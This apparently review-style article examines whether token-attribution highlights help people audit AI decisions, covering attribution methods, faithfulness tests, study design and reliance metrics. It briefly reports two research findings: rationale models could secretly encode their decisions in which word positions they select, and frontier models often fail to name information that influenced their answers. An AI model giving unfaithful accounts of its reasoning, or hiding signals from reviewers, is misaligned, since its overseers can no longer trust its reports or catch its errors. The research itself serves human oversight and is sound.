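# Does Highlighting Tokens Help People Audit AI Decisions?

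## What token highlighting is and why it might help a reviewer

Token highlighting colours individual words in a text to show how a language model handled them. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. A reviewer checks the model's decision or output and can overrule it. Designers of these displays hope the colours will help reviewers catch more of the model's mistakes.

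Content moderation offers an example. In June 2020 YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel for less than a day without giving a specific reason, and Radić guessed that his talk of "black against white" was the cause. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, then ran two hate-speech classifiers over 681,995 comments from five chess channels. The classifiers flagged 1.25% and 0.43% of the comments. The researchers labelled 1,000 of the flagged comments by hand and judged 82.4% harmless, including one that contained the sentence "White's attack on Black is brutal." They suspected that words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" had triggered the classifiers, but did not compute which words mattered.

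Suppose a moderator receives this comment with the verdict "hate speech" and with "Black" and "brutal" in red. The highlighting might help the moderator see that the classifier relied on those words without accounting for the chess context. It might also add nothing, since anyone who knows chess can see the mistake by reading the sentence, or it might make an innocent comment look worse. Experiments are needed to find out which of these happens.

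### How attribution methods score a word

The red in this example would come from feature attribution, a method that scores each part of an input by how much it affected the model's output. An attribution highlight is colour added to the input words to show these scores.

The simplest method, ablation, removes one word and measures the change in the score. For example, an imaginary classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 for "negative" might give 0.3 to the phrase "not bad", 0.8 to "bad" alone, 0.1 to "not" alone and 0.1 when neither word is present. Removing "bad" from the full phrase lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.1, so "bad" gets 0.2. Removing "not" raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8, so "not" gets −0.5. These add up to −0.3, although the two words together raised the score by 0.2. Ablation also fails when words are redundant. If a comment contains two insults and either is enough to get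 it flagged, removing just one changes nothing, so both can get zero.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by averaging a word's effect over every order in which the words could arrive. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on them. The score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

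where $F$ is the set of all the words, $S$ is any subset that leaves out word $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the words of $S$ come before word $i$. With two words, each subset has a weight of one half:

$$\phi_{\text{bad}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.8-0.1)+(0.3-0.1)\big] = 0.45$$

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.1-0.1)+(0.3-0.8)\big] = -0.25$$

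The scores now add up to 0.2, the actual change. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula meets all three of these conditions: the scores sum to the model's output (counting from its starting value), an absent word gets zero, and a word's score never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes more. The display still matters, because a tool that coloured only the words pushing towards "negative" would mark "bad" and leave "not" plain, although the classifier rated the phrase as mostly not negative.

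The number of subsets doubles with each added word, and a comment of twenty words has more than a million, so in practice SHAP estimates the values. LIME, a related method, hides random sets of words, records the outputs and fits a simple linear model to them, whose weights become the scores. All these methods have to replace a missing word with something, perhaps a blank token or words from other texts, because a language model cannot process a gap. The choice of replacement affects the scores.

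Gradient methods work from inside the model. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as those numbers change. For a word that mattered a great deal the gradient can still be close to zero, because the output has already levelled off. Integrated gradients gets round this by starting from an empty baseline input $b$, moving in small steps to the real input $x$, and averaging the gradients on the way:

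$$A_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In principle these scores also sum to the change in output, $f(x)-f(b)$, and they too depend on the choice of baseline.

Highlighting based on attention needs no separate calculation, because many language models already compute weights that govern how much information each step draws from each token. A tool can display these weights as colours. A large weight does not guarantee a large effect on the output, because later parts of the network may not use the information drawn from the token or may cancel it out.

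In a rationale model, one component selects words from the text and another makes the prediction from those words alone. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) used a model of this type in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. Their model tends to select nothing when it rates a comment as harmless, so a moderator looking for abuse that the model missed may have no highlighted words to inspect.

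The methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two others give it the lowest and a fourth gives it a middling score, all for the same prediction by the same model. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually makes little sense until someone has stated what each one assumes.

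When a model writes text, each word it produces becomes input for the next, so someone has to choose whether to score the model's own earlier words along with the prompt. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the scores cover everything the model had read by then, "noir" traces mainly to the French words before it, but if they cover only the English prompt, it traces to "black". In a test on 120 questions with a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the attribution and the user's question 25%. A reviewer who concluded from such highlighting that the prompt hardly mattered would be wrong, even though the scores were calculated correctly.

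### Attribution, error and evidence highlights

Attribution highlights look like two other kinds of highlight that mean different things. Error highlights colour words in the model's output that are flagged as likely to be wrong, either by a detector or based on the model's own uncertainty. Evidence highlights colour passages relevant to the reviewer's question, whether or not those passages influenced the model's decision.

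One example shows how the three kinds of highlight differ. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses a passage in which Newport County A.F.C., a football club based in Newport, Wales, has its headquarters in Ankara, Turkey. The Ankara claim is a planted falsehood. Suppose someone asks a model where the club has its headquarters, and the model answers "Ankara" because of the passage. A correct attribution highlight marks "Ankara" in the passage. An error highlight marks "Ankara" in the answer. An evidence highlight for a reviewer who wants to know whether the answer is right should include "based in Newport, Wales", because that phrase casts doubt on the answer. If the model had answered "Newport" from what it learned in training, a correct attribution highlight would mark almost nothing in the passage,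 but the evidence highlight would not change.

Error highlights are often based on token probabilities. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) describes a tool that colours each token of generated code by the probability $p$ that the model gave it, with red for the lowest. The tool also reports surprisal, $-\log p$, which is high for an unexpected token, and entropy, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, which is high when the model spread its probability over many candidates $v$. None of these values directly measures error. A model may split its probability between two equally good variable names, and it may give "Ankara" a high probability when copying it from a false passage.

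Citations make it easy to confuse attribution with evidence. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Did the Model Use That?* that a source can support an answer that never depended on it. They call a piece of information influential only if the model gives the answer it points to and would rarely give that answer without it. By this standard, a user's correct suggestion has no influence on a model that would have given the same answer anyway.

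### The argument for highlighting

Attribution highlights are meant to show which parts of the input a model used, so that a reviewer can reject a decision made for a bad reason. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cancer detector trained partly on X-rays from a specialist cancer centre that stamps the time in a corner of each image. The detector may learn to rely on the stamp. If the highlight falls there, a doctor can tell that the diagnosis is suspect without knowing anything about neural networks.

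*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how people could use highlights. Someone disputing a decision could point to an unmarked passage and object that the model didn't use it. A developer could tell whether an error came from relying on the wrong text or from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right text.

The marks show what the model used only if they are accurate and complete enough. If the model used the time stamp, a highlight that leaves it out and colours a patch of lung would falsely reassure the doctor.

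A reviewer would probably find it harder to judge the model's reason in text than in the X-ray, where the time stamp is in one place and obviously irrelevant. A text classifier may have relied on word order, a combination of words or something missing from the text, and highlighting shows these poorly. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights. Good reasons can also look bad, since the word "problems" in a product review can be a sign of a satisfied customer. Still, in a study of *RECAST* (2021), a tool that shows which words influence a toxicity model's score, some users remarked on flaws in which words it highlighted.

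Rejecting decisions made for bad reasons helps only if those decisions also tend to be wrong. A classifier that reacts to the word "Black" will flag comments about chess, but also some real racism, and a moderator who rejects every flag based on that word will let the racism through. Carton and colleagues say that explanations have to lead people to overturn the model's mistakes more often than they lead them to disregard its successes. The highlights must also add something to what the reviewer would have noticed from the text and the verdict alone, so experiments need a comparison group without highlights. Finally, the reviewer must not misread the highlights.

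### Whether the marks are faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. A common test deletes the words with the highest scores and measures how much the output changes. The deletions produce unnatural text, and details of the procedure can favour one method over another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies one such bias in an existing pair of measures. Methods that give higher scores on average keep more of the text, so methods are compared on different amounts of text.

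Tests on known cases avoid the problem by planting the right answer. Bastings and colleagues inserted invented tokens into film reviews and online comments and made those tokens determine the label. They then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, and an older type of network on the altered texts. On texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label, these models scored close to 100%, while models that had never seen the tokens in training scored 50%. The trained models were therefore relying on the planted tokens, and a faithful highlight had to mark them. Some of the most popular versions of the highlighting methods did poorly even when the planted pattern was simple, while one that others had dismissed as too simplistic did very well on BERT.

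Zhou, Booth and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A small network with attention predicted the labels with more than 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Rationale models selected the articles almost perfectly. But when the researchers made the articles informative in only one half of each review, these models missed some of the articles that determined the label and selected some that were irrelevant to it.

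Those were small classifiers. Sun and colleagues tested five open text-generating models, from GPT2-XL with 1.5 billion parameters to Qwen2.5-7B, on passages like the one about Newport County. Each passage contradicted what the model would have said unaided, so the answer showed whether the model had used the passage. The researchers then measured how much the five highest scores in the passage reduced uncertainty about whether the model had used it. Ablation typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty. MechLight, the researchers' own method, which displays the weights of the one attention component that contributed most to the answer, removed about 16%. Integrated gradients and ordinary attention removed about 9%.

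Integrated gradients did quite well on a different measure. When the model had copied its answer from a single passage, the method typically ranked the answer word around third. But it ranked the passage's words in much the same way when the model had ignored the passage, so a reviewer could see a sensible-looking highlight and learn little about where the answer came from. Every method became less accurate as passages grew longer. With two long passages, ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, and the attention-based methods the earlier one. It is unknown whether much larger models would give the same results. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that every existing method it tried on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got sharply worse on film reviews whose sentiment was spread across many words.

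Many of these methods need access to a model's internals, which companies often withhold for their strongest models. A reviewer can still ask the model what it relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues gave eleven frontier models questions together with a user's suggested answer, and told them to name any information their answer depended on. They then removed the suggestion to see whether the answer changed. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, ranged from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.66. Nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had influenced their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. Training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the results of such removal tests raised its balanced accuracy from 0.49 to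 0.86.

A more accurate highlighting method fixes false highlights, but not those that are true and unhelpful. If "Black" really did trigger the chess flag, highlighting it in red is faithful, but the moderator may still learn nothing from it. *DMDIntel* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem in hate-speech detection. Removing the words that integrated gradients highlighted sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy, so the highlights were faithful in that sense. But they often covered a narrow set of toxic keywords and left out the context that gave those words their meaning.

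Rationale models can also mislead a reviewer. Their prediction provably uses only the selected words, but Jacovi and Goldberg showed that the component that selects the words could in principle encode its own decision in the pattern of its selection, for example by choosing words near the start for one label and near the end for the other. They trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. On short film reviews, it predicted the model's decision 52% to 63% of the time, depending on the type of rationale model, compared with 50% by chance. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this does not prove the models used such a code. But nothing in the design prevents it, and a reviewer who read the selected words for their meaning would miss it if they did.

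## How to tell whether highlighting helped

Even a faithful highlight may not help, so researchers test highlights on people. The results depend on the task, and studies have counted success at four quite different tasks as "helping". Suppose a classifier flags the comment "White's attack on Black is brutal" as hate speech. A researcher could ask participants to:

- predict what the classifier will output, whether or not that output is right (a simulation task)
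- judge whether the comment is hate speech
- accept or reject the classifier's flag
- find a general flaw in the classifier, such as a habit of flagging talk about chess.

Someone who has seen "Black" highlighted in red on ten flagged comments may correctly predict that the classifier will flag an eleventh, and may also work out the classifier's general flaw. Knowing the flaw could help a developer retrain the classifier. But a moderator has to decide whether the eleventh comment is racist, and can't do that just by predicting the flag or understanding the flaw.

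If there are only two possible answers and the participant can see the model's flag, judging the comment is equivalent to judging whether the flag is correct. With more than two answers, the tasks differ, because a reviewer can rightly reject the model's answer to a four-option exam question and then choose another wrong one. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) note in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* that researchers usually show people the prediction and ask for a final decision, and rarely ask them to accept or reject the prediction outright.

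Many studies measure something other than how well people audit AI decisions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveys 97 user studies of explanations. It lists 31 that measured trust, about 20 that measured how well people and AI made decisions together, and 15 that tested whether people could detect undesired behaviour in a model.

### Success at one task does not carry over to another

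Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) compared several tasks in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a simple pricing formula, and of these, some saw only its estimates while others also saw how it worked. People who saw the workings of a formula with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, were the best at predicting its estimates. But they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw only the estimates of an eight-input formula, although following them more closely would have made their own answers more accurate.

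The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced too high. People who could see the formula's workings corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave much the same results. Neither experiment used highlighted text, so they are not evidence about highlights, but they show that people who do better on a simulation task can be worse at detecting errors.

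Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the substitution directly in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. A proxy task is an easier task that stands in for the real one. For the proxy task, 183 people looked at 24 photographs of meals, each with its true fat content, and predicted whether a simulated AI would say that fat exceeded a given share of the nutrients. In a separate experiment, 102 people answered the fat question themselves, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation. Explanations were either four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

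On the proxy task, people predicted the AI's decisions equally well whether it showed photographs or listed ingredients, and 62% preferred the AI that showed photographs. When people made the decisions themselves, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with lists. A designer who relied on the prediction scores would have seen no difference between the two versions, and one who relied on the decision-makers' preferences would have chosen the version that let more errors through. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

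Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from effort. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's decision from it, but they can skip it when they only have to make a decision themselves. The same reasoning should apply to highlighted words, although this study did not use any.

### What participants should not know

A blind annotator judges an item without seeing the model's decision. If blind annotators do better with highlights, they can't simply be copying the model's answer, unless the highlights give it away. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. To avoid giving away the model's answer, they coloured the ten most important words blue, whether a word pushed the model towards "genuine" or "fake".

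Participants usually also need to be blind to the right answer, because anyone who has it can catch every error by comparing it with the AI's answer, with or without highlights. Feedback partly removes this blindness. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), participants learned after each item whether they had been right, so they could work out during the study how far to trust the AI. Most reviewers at work don't get feedback that quickly.

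Revealing the right answer can make sense in a simulation task. Buçinca and colleagues showed participants the true fat content so that knowledge of nutrition would not affect their predictions. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so a participant who always predicted that it would be right would have scored about 75%, while the actual average was 64%. A simulation score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from a simple strategy like this one.

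Researchers can also hide from participants how the highlights were chosen. People may trust highlights more if they believe a sophisticated method chose them, and would probably ignore highlights they knew were random. If participants can't tell which method was used, any difference in results must come from which words were highlighted, not from expectations about the method.

### Choosing the comparison group

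A no-highlight baseline is a group that does the same task with the same information except the highlights. Lai and Tan's results show why "the same information" matters. Their model, a simple linear classifier, was right on 87% of reviews. For each version of the display, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Review alone | 51.1% |
| Review and prediction | 61.9% |
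| Review, prediction and highlights | 72.5% |
| Review, prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Showing people the prediction and highlights added 21 points compared with showing them the review alone. About half of that gain came from the prediction, so the highlights added at most 11 points. A single sentence about the model's accuracy helped slightly more than the highlights did.

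Bansal and colleagues argue for a tougher baseline that shows the prediction along with the model's confidence. Most models can produce a confidence score, and it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. If adding highlights to the score doesn't help people any further, a designer might as well show the score alone. For a fair test, the highlight group has to see the score too, as it did in Bansal and colleagues' study. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues found that not all earlier studies had made this comparison.

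Random highlights serve as a placebo. Lai and Tan showed another group the same display with the same number of words coloured at random. That group followed the model's prediction 73.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the group with real highlights. Both figures were significantly higher than for people who saw the prediction alone. So some of the effect came from having colour on the page, and the choice of words accounted for about 5 points. However, these figures measure agreement with the model, which is useful only when the model is right.

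### When the model is better than the participants

If the model is much more accurate than the participants, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their scores. Imagine a participant who copies the model on a randomly chosen share $q$ of the hotel reviews and judges the rest unaided. This person's accuracy is

$$0.51(1-q) + 0.87q$$

which comes to 62% when $q$ is 0.3 and 73% when $q$ is 0.6. Those are almost exactly the scores that Lai and Tan measured without and with highlights. At the higher value, the imaginary participant would agree with the model on about 80% of reviews, close to the 78.7% that they observed. Yet this person has no idea which predictions are wrong.

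The match doesn't prove that the real participants copied at random. They followed correct predictions somewhat more often than wrong ones in every version of the display, but with real highlights that difference was not statistically significant. Another of Lai and Tan's results suggests that much of the improvement in accuracy came from people agreeing with the model. Participants who were falsely told that the model was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, were still more accurate than those who were told nothing about its accuracy.

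Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, but none of them showed people and AI together outperforming the AI alone. In one of the eight, the experiment on meals, people scored 46% alone, 68% with the AI's recommendation, and 74% with both the recommendation and an explanation, while the AI scored 75% alone.

Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing product reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. In their toxicity experiment, Carton and colleagues chose comments so that the model was right on only half of them. Samples like these make it easier to see whether people catch errors, but they contain far more errors than most reviewers would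 see at work, which may make people more watchful.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers usually report over-reliance as the share of a model's wrong outputs that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of its right outputs that people reject. A single agreement rate would combine these two errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

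These rates can mislead because agreeing with a wrong answer doesn't always mean relying on it. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues point out that people sometimes make the same mistake as the model independently. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) calls it "detrimental reliance" when someone was already wrong and the AI agreed, and "detrimental over-reliance" when the AI's wrong answer led someone to abandon a right one.

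To tell whether an AI's prediction helped someone, a researcher has to know what that person would have said without it. Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that participants answer once unaided and again after seeing the prediction. The researcher can count how often people switch from a wrong answer to the model's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the model is wrong. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues adapted this to highlights in a study of legal contracts. They collected the first answer after people had the chance to look at the model's prediction, then added highlights and asked again.

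Asking for a first answer can change how people behave. In a third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate every price before they learned there would be a model. Those who then saw how the model worked corrected its mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments had, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd apartments. Buçinca and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they asked 11 people to think aloud while making decisions about meals. Eight preferred the photographs, as people had on the proxy task, and the researchers suspect that thinking aloud made participants pay more attention to the explanations.

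### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer who simply becomes more willing to accept outputs will reject fewer correct ones (less under-reliance) and accept more incorrect ones (more over-reliance). Signal detection theory separates that willingness from the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) recommend it for human oversight of AI.

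The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags any output whose impression passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to checking AI-assisted work:

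$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and $F$ is the same share for right outputs. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.7 becomes 0.52 and 0.3 becomes −0.52. A $d'$ of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. A positive $c$ means that the reviewer leans towards accepting outputs, and a negative $c$ means that the reviewer leans towards flagging them.

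Suppose a reviewer checks 50 wrong and 50 right outputs without highlights, then a similar set with them.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 50 wrong outputs | 35 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 15 | 20 |
| Flags on the 50 right outputs | 15 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| $d'$ | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0.29 |

With highlights, $H$ is 0.6 and $F$ is 0.2, so $d' = 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09$ and $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.25 - 0.84) = 0.29$. Accuracy stays the same and sensitivity barely changes, but the reviewer accepts the AI's decisions more readily. Over-reliance rises from 30% to 40%, and under-reliance falls from 30% to 20%. Measuring only accuracy would miss this change.

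Whether that shift does harm depends on how common errors are and what they cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a formula for the best threshold. The reviewer should flag an output when the impression it gives is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\cdot\frac{V_{\text{accept}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{catch}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

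The $V$ terms are the values of accepting a right output and catching a wrong one, and the $C$ terms measure how bad each kind of mistake is. If half the outputs are wrong and the stakes are equal, $\beta^*$ is 1 and the best $c$ is 0, so the highlights moved the reviewer away from the best threshold. If only one output in ten is wrong, $\beta^*$ rises to 9 and the best $c$ is about 2. A reviewer using that threshold would catch only about 7% of the wrong outputs, because flagging more would cause too many false alarms. But if a missed error is also nine times as bad as a false alarm, and correct decisions earn nothing extra, the best $c$ returns to 0. The best $c$ therefore depends on the error rate and the stakes, but a higher $d'$ is always an improvement.

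*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction between how often people follow the AI and how well they tell situations apart.

A reviewer who catches five errors out of five has an $H$ of 1, which makes $d'$ infinite. To avoid this, researchers usually add half a hit to the count and one to the total, which turns 5/5 into 5.5/6, or 92%. Wrong outputs are often scarcer than right ones, so estimates of $H$ are less certain than estimates of $F$. *Interacting with fallible AI* therefore uses a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for $d'$ and $c$ instead of a single number for each. The formulas also assume that reviewers' impressions of right outputs vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. If they don't, a change of threshold alone can look like a change in sensitivity.

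### How to read a null result

If a study finds no significant difference between people with and without highlights, there may be no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Carton and colleagues recruited 80 people per condition to have 80% power to detect a 5-point change in accuracy, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 2 points.

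With only 100 outputs in each condition, the imaginary reviewer's results are too imprecise to show whether highlighting helped. The 95% confidence interval for the change in $d'$ runs from about −0.7 to 0.8, so the highlights could have made the reviewer much better or much worse at spotting errors. The interval for the change in $c$ runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so even the shift towards acceptance could be chance. With thirty similar reviewers, both intervals would be about five times narrower.

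An equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is too small to matter. The researcher chooses in advance the smallest difference that would matter, say 3 points of accuracy, and tests whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −3 and +3.

Bansal and colleagues' published results allow a rough check of this kind. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's prediction and confidence scored 89% on average, and those who also saw highlights for the predicted answer scored 88%. The standard deviations were 5 and 6 points, with around 100 people in each group. The 90% interval for the effect of highlights is therefore about 2.3 points worse to 0.3 points better. This result passes a test with a 3-point margin but not one with a 2-point margin, because highlights could still lower scores by slightly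 more than 2 points. The interval also makes a gain of even 1 point look unlikely, which is much more informative than reporting "no significant difference".

That interval covers overall accuracy, which a study can estimate precisely while revealing little about how people handle errors. The AI was wrong on only 8 of the 50 beer reviews, and every participant saw the same 8. More participants would give a more precise estimate for those 8 reviews, but testing whether the result holds for other mistakes would require a larger set of wrong outputs. Lai and Tan's participants each saw even fewer wrong predictions, between two and three on average.

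## Whether highlights help people predict a model or find its flaws

Predicting a model's output and finding a general flaw in it, two of the four tasks that researchers have counted as "helping," test how well people understand the model. Highlights might be more useful for these tasks than for helping a moderator judge a case, since they are meant to show what the model responds to.

### Guessing a classifier's output from highlighted words

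In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) paid online workers to guess the output of small neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another classified newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism. More than 400 workers took part for each set of texts. They saw texts with 10 or 20 words highlighted, chosen either at random or by an attribution method. They had to guess the network's decision even if they thought it was wrong.

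| Highlighted words | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroup messages |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Ablation | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 85.1% | 79.0% |

The workers used the highlights. When Nguyen highlighted random words in place of eight of the ten gradient-chosen words in each film review, the workers' accuracy fell from about 86% to 65%.

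However, Nguyen had no group without highlights, and random highlights are a poor substitute. The network was right in 62% of the film-review trials, so a worker who ignored the colours and correctly reported each review's sentiment would have scored 62%. Workers with random highlights scored only 52%, probably because the coloured words misled them. Measured against 62% rather than 52%, the best attribution method's gain on film reviews falls from 35 points to about 25. The same calculation for newsgroup messages lowers the gain from 17 points to about 10.

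Some highlights failed even though they marked the right words. The film network had learned to treat "quentin" and "clint" as positive, presumably because its training set had favourable reviews that mentioned people with those names. The network wrongly rated one negative review as positive, and the ten words highlighted in it included both names and "unhappy". Most workers guessed wrong on this review. The colours showed which words mattered but not whether each one made the rating more positive or more negative.

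### Label leakage

People in this experiment can guess the network's answer correctly without understanding the network. One review calls Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive, then complains that the film has none of his usual comedy. The network wrongly rated it positive, largely because of words such as "funniest" and "hilarious". Anyone who sees those two words highlighted can guess "positive" without learning how the network would treat the next review. This problem is called label leakage, because the highlights shown during the test reveal the model's answer.

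A tool could colour the first word of a text when the classifier's answer is "positive" and the last word when it is "negative". People who received feedback would soon predict every answer correctly, but they would know nothing about how the classifier decides. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that rationale models could encode answers by position, which would have the same effect. Highlights that only reveal the answer don't help a reviewer, who can already see it.

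Using one colour for all important words, as Lai and Tan did, is only a partial remedy. It hides the direction in which each word pushed, but "funniest" still suggests "positive" in any colour. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used stronger safeguards in two kinds of test:

- In forward simulation, people study explained examples, then predict the model's output on new texts that have no explanations.
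- In counterfactual simulation, people see a text, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of the text. The output stays the same for half of the edits, so repeating the original answer scores only 50%.

They used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions in the forward test, so that someone who always assumed the model was right would also score 50%.

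### What remains when the highlights are gone

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students, who had each taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, on two classifiers. One rated sentences from film reviews and was right 81% of the time. The other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the classifier's outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again.

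The explanations took five forms. LIME gave a short list of features with their weights. For film reviews, this is the closest of the five to highlighting. Anchor gave a rule, such as that a certain word nearly always leads to the same output. The prototype method showed a similar training example, and the decision-boundary method showed small edits that would reverse the output. The composite method combined these four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points for both kinds of test combined, with the 95% margin of error in brackets.

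| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) |
| Composite | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) |

Before seeing explanations, students predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on census records. None of the explanation methods clearly improved their predictions on text, but the margins of error are so wide that LIME could have raised accuracy by 10 points or lowered it by 8. The one clear gain, from LIME on census records, may be due to chance, because ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result even if no method works. When Hase and Bansal combined the two kinds of data, the prototype method also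 improved counterfactual predictions, by 9.5 points (±8.6).

Two of their examples show where word weights help and where they don't. The classifier rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME attributed this mostly to "funny" and "moment". The edited sentence, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", kept both words, so the output was likely to stay positive, and it did. With LIME or prototype explanations, five of six responses were correct, up from three of six. In the other example, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the output changed to negative. LIME had given tiny weights to all the words it listed, so the explanation didn't suggest that changing them would matter. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after students had seen various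 kinds of explanations.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. Rong and colleagues similarly report in their survey that explanations made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on their measured understanding.

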